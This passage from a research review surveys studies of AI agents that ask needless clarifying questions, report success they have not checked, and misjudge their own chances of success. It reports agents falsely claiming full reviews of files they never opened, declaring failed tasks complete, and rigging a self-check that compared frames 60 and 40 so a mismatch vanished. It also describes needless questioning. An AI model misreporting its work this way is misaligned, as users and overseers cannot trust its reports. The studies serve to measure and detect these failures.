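The agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, 53% one that the user had already stated, and 23% no requirement at all. Many users had asked to review the agent's work before it acted, so the questions in the last two groups were not all needless. One user, for example, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer.

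Users' requests to review first explain much of the asking. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review first and 16% of runs where the user told them to act. Some of the 23% of questions that didn't concern a requirement may also have been worthwhile, since a user can care about things the scoring doesn't cover.

The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. Two people checked a closely related judgement, whether the user had stated a given requirement. Their answers matched the model's in 88% and 85% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the model labelled most requirements as stated.

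The original instructions for the action tasks give a cleaner test, because they were complete and no simulated user had rewritten them. Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question on 28% of these tasks (ten of only 36), GPT-6 Astra and MiniMax M3 on 25% each, and Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on none. These questions could not have been about missing requirements, but some may have been reasonable requests for confirmation before sending an email or placing an order.

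On the information tasks, where users left out more, most models rarely asked questions. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of the runs with simulated users, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other seven models in fewer than 5%. Across both kinds of task, there were 1,230 runs in which agents scored lower with a simulated user than with the original instruction. In 17% of those, the agent lost points only for requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent tried to do what the user had said but made a mistake that a question about missing details would not have prevented.

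### What happened when an agent had to ask

To test whether more questions would help, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. The share of runs with simulated users in which it asked a question rose from 38% to 100%. Task completion, the average share of requirements the agent met, went from 43% to 42%, well within the margin of error. Users didn't state more of their requirements, either. On the information tasks, they had stated 76% by the end of the ordinary runs and 74% by the end of the runs with a required question.

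On action tasks with the original instruction, completion fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five that went to failure, the simulated user had answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction. One answer gave a year that didn't match the data on the site, and another asked the agent to check by message before hiring someone. The agent obeyed and never submitted anything.

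The simulated users also did this in the main experiment, where 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, though the site had data only for 2024. All four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and succeeded.

The forced questions were therefore a poor test of how much asking helps with real people. A real user who adds a condition usually means it, so an agent that respects it is right to do so, even if the scoring counts a failure. The test does show that requiring a question every time is a bad way to fix missed questions. The requirement made the agent ask even when instructions were complete and it had little to gain, and it added about ten steps to each run.

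### Asking in everyday use

Data from real users avoid this problem, but they don't show which questions were necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

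Claude Code's tendency to ask more questions on complex tasks suggests that it doesn't ask at random, since those tasks usually leave more undecided. But an agent could double its questions on hard tasks and still ask the wrong ones. Product features also affect the number of questions, such as a mode in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work.

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). That is useful if the choice depends on the user's preferences, but needless if one approach is plainly better. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, which was needless only if Claude could have got them itself. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions. Claude may have needed to ask a question in some of these cases, but in others the user may just have been correcting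 its mistakes.

### Which models over-ask?

The clearest evidence of over-asking comes from Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, which often asked questions about coding problems even when human reviewers had found the reports complete. Both models are now out of date. Among later models, the evidence is strongest for GPT-5.2, which asked in more than half of its attempts at office tasks even when agents could manage without the missing detail. But its instructions had encouraged it to ask, and its questions on coding tasks were very useful.

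Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra plausibly over-ask on web tasks that involve an action, but whether they do depends on how many of their confirmations users would have wanted. The evidence here doesn't establish that Claude Code over-asks in everyday use. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked so rarely on the web tasks that over-asking can't be a significant problem for them there. All four models faced the same tasks and simulated users, so the difference in how often they asked must come from the models.

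## How often do agents report success they have not checked?

Agents often report success that their checks do not support, but the rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count. Agents misled the user in more than half of runs in one demanding test, while severe cases occurred about 2% of the time in real coding sessions. An agent may check nothing, check too weakly, or find a problem and report success anyway. The database agent, for example, could skip the tests, run tests that include no customer with a single name, or see a test fail and still report that everything works.

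These failures may have different causes. An agent that is wrongly sure of its work has no reason to check it, so a poor sense of uncertainty easily explains a skipped check. It is a less obvious explanation when an agent reports success just after seeing something go wrong. However, most studies count false reports rather than missing checks.

### No check was made

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which agents review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. One task is to audit the security of a billing service with 100 files, and another is to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers instructed agents to say how they had scoped the review. For the eight commercial models, all the files fitted in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so these models did not skip files for lack of room.

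In 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file unread. They misled the user in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, either by falsely claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5%). In the remaining fifth, they admitted that the review was partial. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

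The models misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 of its 100 runs. It falsely claimed a full review in 36 of those runs and admitted to the unread files in the other 25. Grok 4.6 left files unread in 82 runs but made only eight false claims. In 54 runs, it didn't mention the unread files.

Smyth and colleagues compared an agent's report with a record of what its tools had returned, so they didn't need to judge whether the agent meant to deceive. A program counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file. A false claim of a full review counted as an overclaim whether the agent had lied, lost track, or assumed that compiling a file was as good as reading it.

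A language model still had to classify each report as claiming a full review, admitting the gap or not mentioning it. These judgements about wording were fairly stable. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the classification eight times for each incomplete run, all eight answers agreed in 91% of cases. The test for opening a file was also lenient. Of the runs that passed it for every file, 18% had read less than half of the lines.

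Losing track of a few files can't explain most of these false claims. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The agents could easily have compared the files they had opened with a list of the folder's contents.

Leaving files unread also led agents to miss defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time if they had read all the lines that revealed it and 2% of the time if they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed 77%, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot.

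The tasks were made demanding because simpler ones had not reliably produced false claims, so agents probably skip less in ordinary work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the project's tests before their final message in all 288 of the steps examined. Those tasks asked for new tests, so it was obvious to run them. Agents may be much more reliable about a quick, familiar check than about reading hundreds of files.

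### Did the agents lack information?

An agent might also declare success because it can't see that it has failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as setting up a row of dominoes or fitting a graphics card into its slot. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) controlled the arms. The agents could declare a task complete, give up, or carry on until they ran out of time or turns. A program scored the physical result but didn't show the agents the score.

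Claude Code declared completion in 82% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 71%. In a closer analysis of 23 of the tasks, Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. But the agents still had some visual feedback, because the software sent them new camera images after every reply that moved an arm.

Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the last images each agent had received, in a fresh context with no record of the attempt, and asked whether the task had succeeded. It detected 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's, while confirming 95% of Claude Code's true claims and 99% of Codex's.

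Missing information therefore can't explain most of the false claims on these tasks. The agents already had images that showed the failure but did not judge them correctly. Codex and the judge used the same underlying model, so an inability to interpret the images is unlikely to explain Codex's false claims. It could still explain Claude Code's, because Claude Code used a different model from the judge.

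But the result doesn't show that the agents knew they had failed. The judge had only one question to answer, while an agent at the end of a long attempt may never have considered it, or may have trusted its own plan too much. Either would be a failure to recognise uncertainty, but an agent that habitually ends by reporting success would behave the same way.

The result also applies only where the final images show the outcome. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks on which the judge rejected many true claims, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, and one task that neither agent completed. On tasks like the tune, an agent may have had too little information to tell whether it had succeeded.

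*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less information. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agents saw only the view in front of them and were not told whether an action had worked. They had to finish with a report, and the study scored separately whether the agent had achieved the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

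Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%, but Doubao both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1%, and InternVL in only 17.4%. InternVL achieved the goal in 399 episodes, and in 201 of those it kept moving around until it ran out of steps, without making any report. Failing to report a success is the opposite of claiming an unverified one, so agents don't all lean towards announcing success.

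Other models reported too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 70% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54%. Across the ten models Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The agent may have misjudged the scene, or it may have reported success to get out of the task.

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. The share of tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by 12 to 13 percentage points for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose by only 2 points for GPT-5.4, which still made false reports in half of its episodes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of tasks completed and correctly reported rose by only 1 point.

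More information therefore helped some models much more than others. The signals covered single actions, not whether the task was complete, so a more direct signal might have helped further. All these models are older than the ones in RUIBench.

### The check was too weak

Many agents check their work, but the check doesn't support what they then claim. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The model ran in a harness called openJiuwen and wrote a closing report on 35 of the tasks. All 35 reports stated that every requirement had been verified.

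Li, Zhou and colleagues looked only at failures, so any report of complete success was bound to be wrong. Notably, the agent didn't acknowledge a gap in any of the 35 reports. The sample covers one model in one harness, and it can't show how often such reports are wrong in general.

Agents on this benchmark can't see the tests that will grade them, so they have to devise their own. One task was to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a hidden reference exactly. Kimi K3 made real repairs that reduced the mismatch by more than a factor of 100. It then compared frame 60 of its own model of the console with frame 40 of the actual output, instead of removing the remaining error. The measured mismatch fell to zero and the agent reported a pixel-perfect picture, but 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

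A better check was possible, because the same model passed every test for this task in a different harness. The openJiuwen software reminds the model to go over all the requirements before it finishes, and it did so on 54 of the 63 tasks in the full set. After the reminder in the console task, the model spent seven more turns checking but used the same faulty comparison. The reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues compared.

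An agent can also write a test that is too easy. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the coding agent OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its work failed all three hidden tests. Checking each step can also miss errors in the final result. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether a robot had grasped or placed an object correctly. A robot arm can pass these checks for every domino and still leave a gap in the row. Over 60 episodes, Claude Code made 14 false claims of completion without the checks and 13 with them.

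An agent sometimes reads the evidence without examining it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without testing the version it was given.

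Weak checks are common in everyday software work as well. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real changes and running real checks.

In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done".

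Only 4% of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or what those actions had changed. Reports of invented work therefore seem much rarer than reports that conclude too much from real work. However, this sample contains only problems that users noticed, and a plugin that hangs is easier to notice than a file the agent never read.

A weak check counts as under-checking only if a better one was worth the effort. Trying the plugin clearly was, since it took the user only a moment. On some of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent may have had no practical way to find the error without seeing the hidden tests.

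These weak checks also left usable evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work up to that point. In a separate sample, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when they gave it the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. Most of the errors were therefore visible in the agent's own records to a reader who knew what to look for. Human annotators had labelled the claims from those same records, so the test leaves out errors that the records couldn't reveal.

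### The agent saw a problem and reported success anyway

In three of the 35 closing reports on Terminal-Bench, the agent had seen a discrepancy in its own checks and explained it away. It blamed a fault in its test, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behaviour the software already had. Each time, the agent's work failed the hidden test because of that same discrepancy.

Similarly, in one robot episode, Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that one blue domino had fallen. The fallen domino broke the chain, so the task had failed, but Codex declared it complete. Codex disclosed the problem, but either failed to see that it mattered or declared success in spite of it.

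A lack of evidence can't explain these cases, but a bad estimate of uncertainty could. An agent might sincerely believe that its test is more likely to be faulty than its work. Or it might blame the test because that lets it report success, and its final report would look the same.

We don't know how common this failure is. Three cases in 35 is a small number from a single combination of model and harness, and researchers can count a case only if the agent leaves some sign that it noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues found that 6% of the challenged claims misreported the outcome of a check, but some of these claims came from agents that had cut the output short and never saw the full result. One agent reported "All clean" after keeping only a summary line from a tool that looks for errors in code. A later run found an error and showed that the same summary line could appear alongside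 problems.

### False reports in real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding sessions from public projects for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the largest study of real use. They used a language model to find episodes of misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that led the developer to object or to correct the agent. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, the agent said that something worked and the developer replied that it didn't.

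This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The share may have grown because agents improved faster at other things, such as writing correct code.

A shift toward command-line tools may also explain part of the growth. Inaccurate reports made up 27% of episodes in command-line tools and 20% in code editors, and command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. Tang and colleagues found that the share still rose within each type of tool, but neither increase was statistically significant.

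Yang and colleagues looked for false reports whether or not the user had complained. They took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the record of the work. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim and 13% contained three or more. They describe this as a result for their sample, which may not hold for coding agents in general.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, reports a much lower figure. It found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

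False reports also waste users' time. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. One case in ten took more than half an hour. A check could prevent these delays, which is a reason to check even when the error does no lasting damage.

### Why these rates can't be compared

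The rates differ partly because researchers use different denominators. In its robot episodes, Claude Code falsely claimed completion in 82% of the episodes it failed, 26% of its completion claims were false, and 25% of all its episodes ended in a false claim. The 82% figure is high because Claude Code nearly always declared completion, whether or not it had succeeded.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
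|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | Reviews that left files unread | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports about unread files | All reviews | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | False claims of completion | Failed robot episodes | 82% and 71% |
| Bai and colleagues | False claims of completion | All claims of completion | 26% and 22% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Reports that everything was verified | Closing reports on failed tasks | 100% (35 of 35) |
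| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | Episodes in which a developer objected | 23% |
| Transluce | Severe misrepresentation of success | All sessions | About 2% |

The choice of denominator can make an improvement look like a decline. In a second experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that work under the main one. Using subagents raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 81% to 94%. But it also made incomplete reviews much less common, so the share of all reviews that misled the user about unread files fell from 46% to 31%.

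Tang and colleagues' 23% figure counts episodes, not sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, and one session can contain several, so at most 18% of the sessions had a counted episode. The figure also leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention. The true share of sessions with a false report could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

The 37% and 2% figures are also compatible, because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong count of items on a to-do list, while Transluce counted only severe cases. The studies of real use aren't fully independent, because Yang and colleagues drew their 339 challenged claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and both teams used sessions from the same public collection.

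None of these figures measures the rate of under-checking. Yang and colleagues didn't label a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and a developer has no reason to object to an unchecked change that happens to work. These studies therefore miss many skipped checks that did no harm, and they include some false reports that no reasonable check would have prevented. To measure under-checking, researchers would have to record which checks were available in each run, how much effort each would have taken and how likely each was to find an error.

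## Do agents know when a request is unclear or their work is wrong?

Agents often have some information that a request is unclear or that their work is wrong, but their words and actions reflect it poorly. When three leading coding models judged finished work, they rated it far too highly and barely distinguished good work from bad. Agents were much better at judging their answers on web search tasks. Models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to, yet still answer it without finding out what the user meant. Researchers can often predict failure better from a model's internal activity than from its output, but it is less clear how much the model uses that information.

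### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. For each change, or patch, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance that it would work.

One evaluator made its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code. Others made theirs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, after reading the agent's work so far. One read the finished patch, and another read it with instructions to look for bugs. None of them could run the tests, so their estimates show how sure a model is before a check, which is what matters when an agent decides whether to run one. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC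 in brackets.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
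| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

On the finished patches, the models predicted success 61% to 77% of the time but succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. Their AUROC scores of 0.51 to 0.58 were close to chance. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

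Many of these estimates are still too low to justify skipping a quick test. In the earlier example, an agent should check whenever its confidence is below 95%, or below 83% if the check removes only 30% of errors. Claude's estimates averaged 61%, and at that level an agent should run the tests in either case. Gemini's estimates were often close to 100%, so they could more easily explain skipped tests. If an agent with Claude's estimates skips a two-minute test, it probably gives too much weight to the time it takes, or decides without using its estimate.

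Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models judge it. All three had slightly higher AUROC scores before the work than after it, but with only 100 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The evaluator that judged the task before the work gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The evaluator that judged the finished patch found it plausible and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reasonable-looking patch distracts the evaluator from what made the task hard.

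A preference for its own work could also inflate a model's estimates. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT solved more tasks, so both models may have recognised better work. Both were overconfident whichever model had written the patch.

### A bias that changes sign during a run

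Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17% three quarters of the way through the work, ten points below its true success rate, but 61% for the finished patch. A bias that shifts from underconfidence to overconfidence during a run can cause both over-asking and under-checking, which a constant bias can't. An agent with these estimates would be too doubtful late in the work, when it might ask for help it didn't need, and too confident at the end, when it had to decide whether to check.

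This doesn't prove that any single agent changed its mind, because the estimates came from separate evaluators with different information. One evaluator read the work three quarters of the way through, including all the false starts, while the other saw only the finished patch. The second estimate might have been higher just because that evaluator had seen fewer reasons to worry.

For doubt to cause needless questions, an agent would also have to seriously doubt tasks it was likely to complete. If a question is worthwhile below 80% confidence, it is worthwhile at both 17% and 27%, so an agent that mistakes one for the other on a hard task asks a question it should ask anyway. Claude's estimates show a weak sign of doubt on the wrong tasks, falling during the run by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 points on tasks it failed. GPT and Gemini showed no clear difference of this kind, and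 their average estimates never fell below their true success rates.

Lin and colleagues ran a better test, because they had the same agent state its chance of success at every step. Two models looked up articles to answer 300 questions, and two others did household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. The table compares the agents' average estimates with the share of runs that succeeded.

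| Model | Task | Early estimates | Late estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 10 points too low | 29 points too high |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 25 points too high | 61 points too high |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |

Both Qwen models were underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. This matches the timing of over-asking and under-checking better than Claude's pattern does, since questions usually help an agent most near the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama were overconfident throughout, so on average their estimates would not lead to needless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the Gemini model Kaddour and colleagues tested. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its average calibration error was about twice as large, so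 a more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

The late figures cover only runs that were still going, and most of those failed, because an agent that succeeds usually finishes early. Part of the shift may therefore come from agents failing to lower their estimates as time ran out. Gemini's late figure is also based on only 13 estimates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar change within a single agent. In some failed runs, the agent started with low confidence, reflected on the problem and adopted a solution it had made up. Its confidence might rise from 50% to 90% in the process, even though its initial doubt was reasonable.

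Lin and colleagues also found that an agent can be too doubtful about its individual actions while being too confident about the task as a whole. On the household tasks, the agents stated their confidence in both. Late in the run, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was 31 points too low for its actions and 42 points too high for the task. Llama showed the same pattern, with its confidence in its actions 13 points too low.

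This could cause both faults without any change over time. An agent that doubts each action might ask "Shall I run this?" too often, and then report success because it is too sure of the overall result. However, the figures for single actions are based on a generous standard. An action counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal, so an agent that used a stricter standard would look too doubtful.

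### Telling the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the evaluator to search a finished patch for faults before estimating whether it was correct. Compared with the ordinary evaluator, which only judged correctness, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of each evaluation, from $0.23 to $0.52.

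Calibration can improve in two ways here. The evaluator may become more pessimistic about every patch, which helps because most of the patches fail. Or it may lower its estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which also improves discrimination. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed |
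|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for successful and failed patches, so searching for bugs barely helped it identify the bad ones. A statistical adjustment to its ordinary estimates improved calibration far more. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failed patches, which suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

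In one task, looking for bugs led to a more accurate estimate of whether a patch would work. The patch, for the online book catalogue Open Library, added a new identifier to the list of fields the software fetches. The ordinary evaluator noted that this matched how the software handled other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The evaluator looking for bugs read further and found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

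In that case, the model could recognise the fault once it looked for it. Similarly, a fresh judge in RUIBench spotted most of the robot agents' false claims from images the agents already had. A high estimate may therefore result from under-checking as well as cause it. The agent looks for signs that its work is right, finds them, and has no reason to look further.

### Tasks on which agents judge themselves better

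In some settings, agents can tell their right answers from their wrong ones much better than chance. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) research hard questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. At the final step, the average AUROC was 0.85, and individual scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across the models and three sets of questions. Even the lowest score was well above the scores for finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

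The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A typical question described a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. An agent that finds someone who fits all the clues has good evidence that it is right, and one that hasn't found anyone can tell that it is guessing. But a patch can look correct and still break something the agent never read. The agents in *Last Step Matters* also judged their own full search, while the evaluators of finished patches saw only the result.

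Confidence was much less useful earlier in the search. Halfway through, none of the measures that Li, Yu and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor guide to the final answer. On such tasks, confidence gives an agent a good basis for deciding at the end whether to check its work, but little basis for deciding midway whether to ask for help.

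On other tasks, the number of steps an agent has taken predicts success better than the agent's own estimate. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, the agents' stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.29 for Llama, which means Llama tended to state higher chances when it was going to fail. A prediction based only on the step count scored about 0.76 for both, since long runs usually failed.

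More recent results also suggest that coding agents discriminate only weakly between work that passes and work that fails. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code and classified 2,157 of their final reports. The agents reported a stage complete, without naming any failing check or missing requirement, in 73% of the stages they passed and 52% of those they failed. Counting such reports as high confidence and all others as low confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.6.

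Some of these agents knew that something was wrong. The two Claude models named a gap in 68% and 52% of their failed stages, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Yet the Claude models stopped with time left, which unawareness can't explain. They may already have tried everything they could think of.

### Stating the two doubts separately

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate their doubt about the request separately from their doubt about the work. At each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

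1. It reasons about the task and rates its request uncertainty, u, from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing), with an explanation.
2. It proposes an action and rates its confidence, c, that the action will bring it closer to finishing, again with an explanation.
3. If u is at least 0.5, it asks for clarification. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It adds both ratings and both explanations to its history, so that it can take them into account at later steps.

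Whether the agent asks depends only on u, its uncertainty about the request. It can therefore be unsure of its next action without asking the user, or be confident in that action and still ask about a vague request.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on online shopping tasks and on household tasks from ALFWorld. In about half of the tasks, the request left out a detail, such as the colour of an item to buy or where to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full one.

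The main measure was F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the percentage of the tasks the agent asked about that were unclear, and recall is the percentage of the unclear tasks that it asked about. On the household tasks, the method's average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than that of a baseline in which agents stated a single confidence score and 36% higher than that of a second baseline in which agents could also see their earlier scores. But an agent that asked about every task would have scored about 0.67, because its recall would have been 100% and its precision about 50%. A high F1 therefore doesn't show that an agent avoids needless questions.

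The models behind these averages behave very differently, as the table shows for two of them. The last column is the share of clear tasks on which the agent asked a question, calculated from Matsnev's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | Asked on clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Household | 94% | 48% | About 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Household | 59% | 93% | About 66% |
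| GPT-5.1 | Shopping | 27% | 11% | About 26% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Shopping | 55% | 70% | About 58% |

On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked a needless question but missed half of the unclear requests. DeepSeek caught nearly all of the unclear requests but also questioned two thirds of the clear ones. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked more often when the request was clear than when it was vague, so its ability to tell clear household requests from unclear ones did not carry over.

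DeepSeek asked needless questions on the household tasks largely because the threshold was too low. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, precision rose to 80% and recall was 98%. DeepSeek could evidently tell most clear requests from vague ones, but it rated many clear requests between the two thresholds. On the shopping tasks, the same change cut recall from 70% to 14%, so no single threshold suited both sets of tasks.

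Rating the request separately didn't make the agents less overconfident about their work. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every set of tasks, and its expected calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.66. The extra ratings also seemed to distract the agents. Across all models and tasks, the average success rate was 28.6% with the simplest baseline and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and very little on what to do.

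A model that gives two ratings doesn't necessarily have two internal estimates. An agent can rate how unclear a request is and how likely its work is to be right separately, even if both numbers come from the same general sense of uncertainty, particularly when the prompt describes what each number should mean. Matsnev's prompt also told agents to be meticulous about anything the request left open, and required them to ask above the threshold. Some of the improvement in F1 may have come from these instructions rather than from a better estimate.

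### Recognising an unclear request without acting on it

Models can notice that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

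This comparison overstates how well the models detect ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that often says "ambiguous" will catch most of the ambiguous questions even if it is not good at telling them from clear ones. The judging prompt may also have led the models to consider ambiguity when they otherwise wouldn't have. Giving a likely answer is often reasonable in a chat, where the user can easily correct a wrong guess. The models in this study are also old by now, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

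Newer models often ask for clarification but can't always use the answer. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 173 questions about company accounts. Meta's operating income, for example, could mean the figure for the whole company or for one of its divisions. The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity, but none answered more than 44% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 was right 20% of the time when it could ask questions and 95% of the time when it was told the user's meaning at the start.

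The simulated user could answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so an agent might have needed several well-chosen questions to find the right meaning. But requiring GPT-5 to ask four questions reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. An agent that recognizes an unclear request but doesn't turn the replies into a correct answer gains little from asking. Better estimates of request uncertainty would not help it use the replies.

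### Evidence from inside the model

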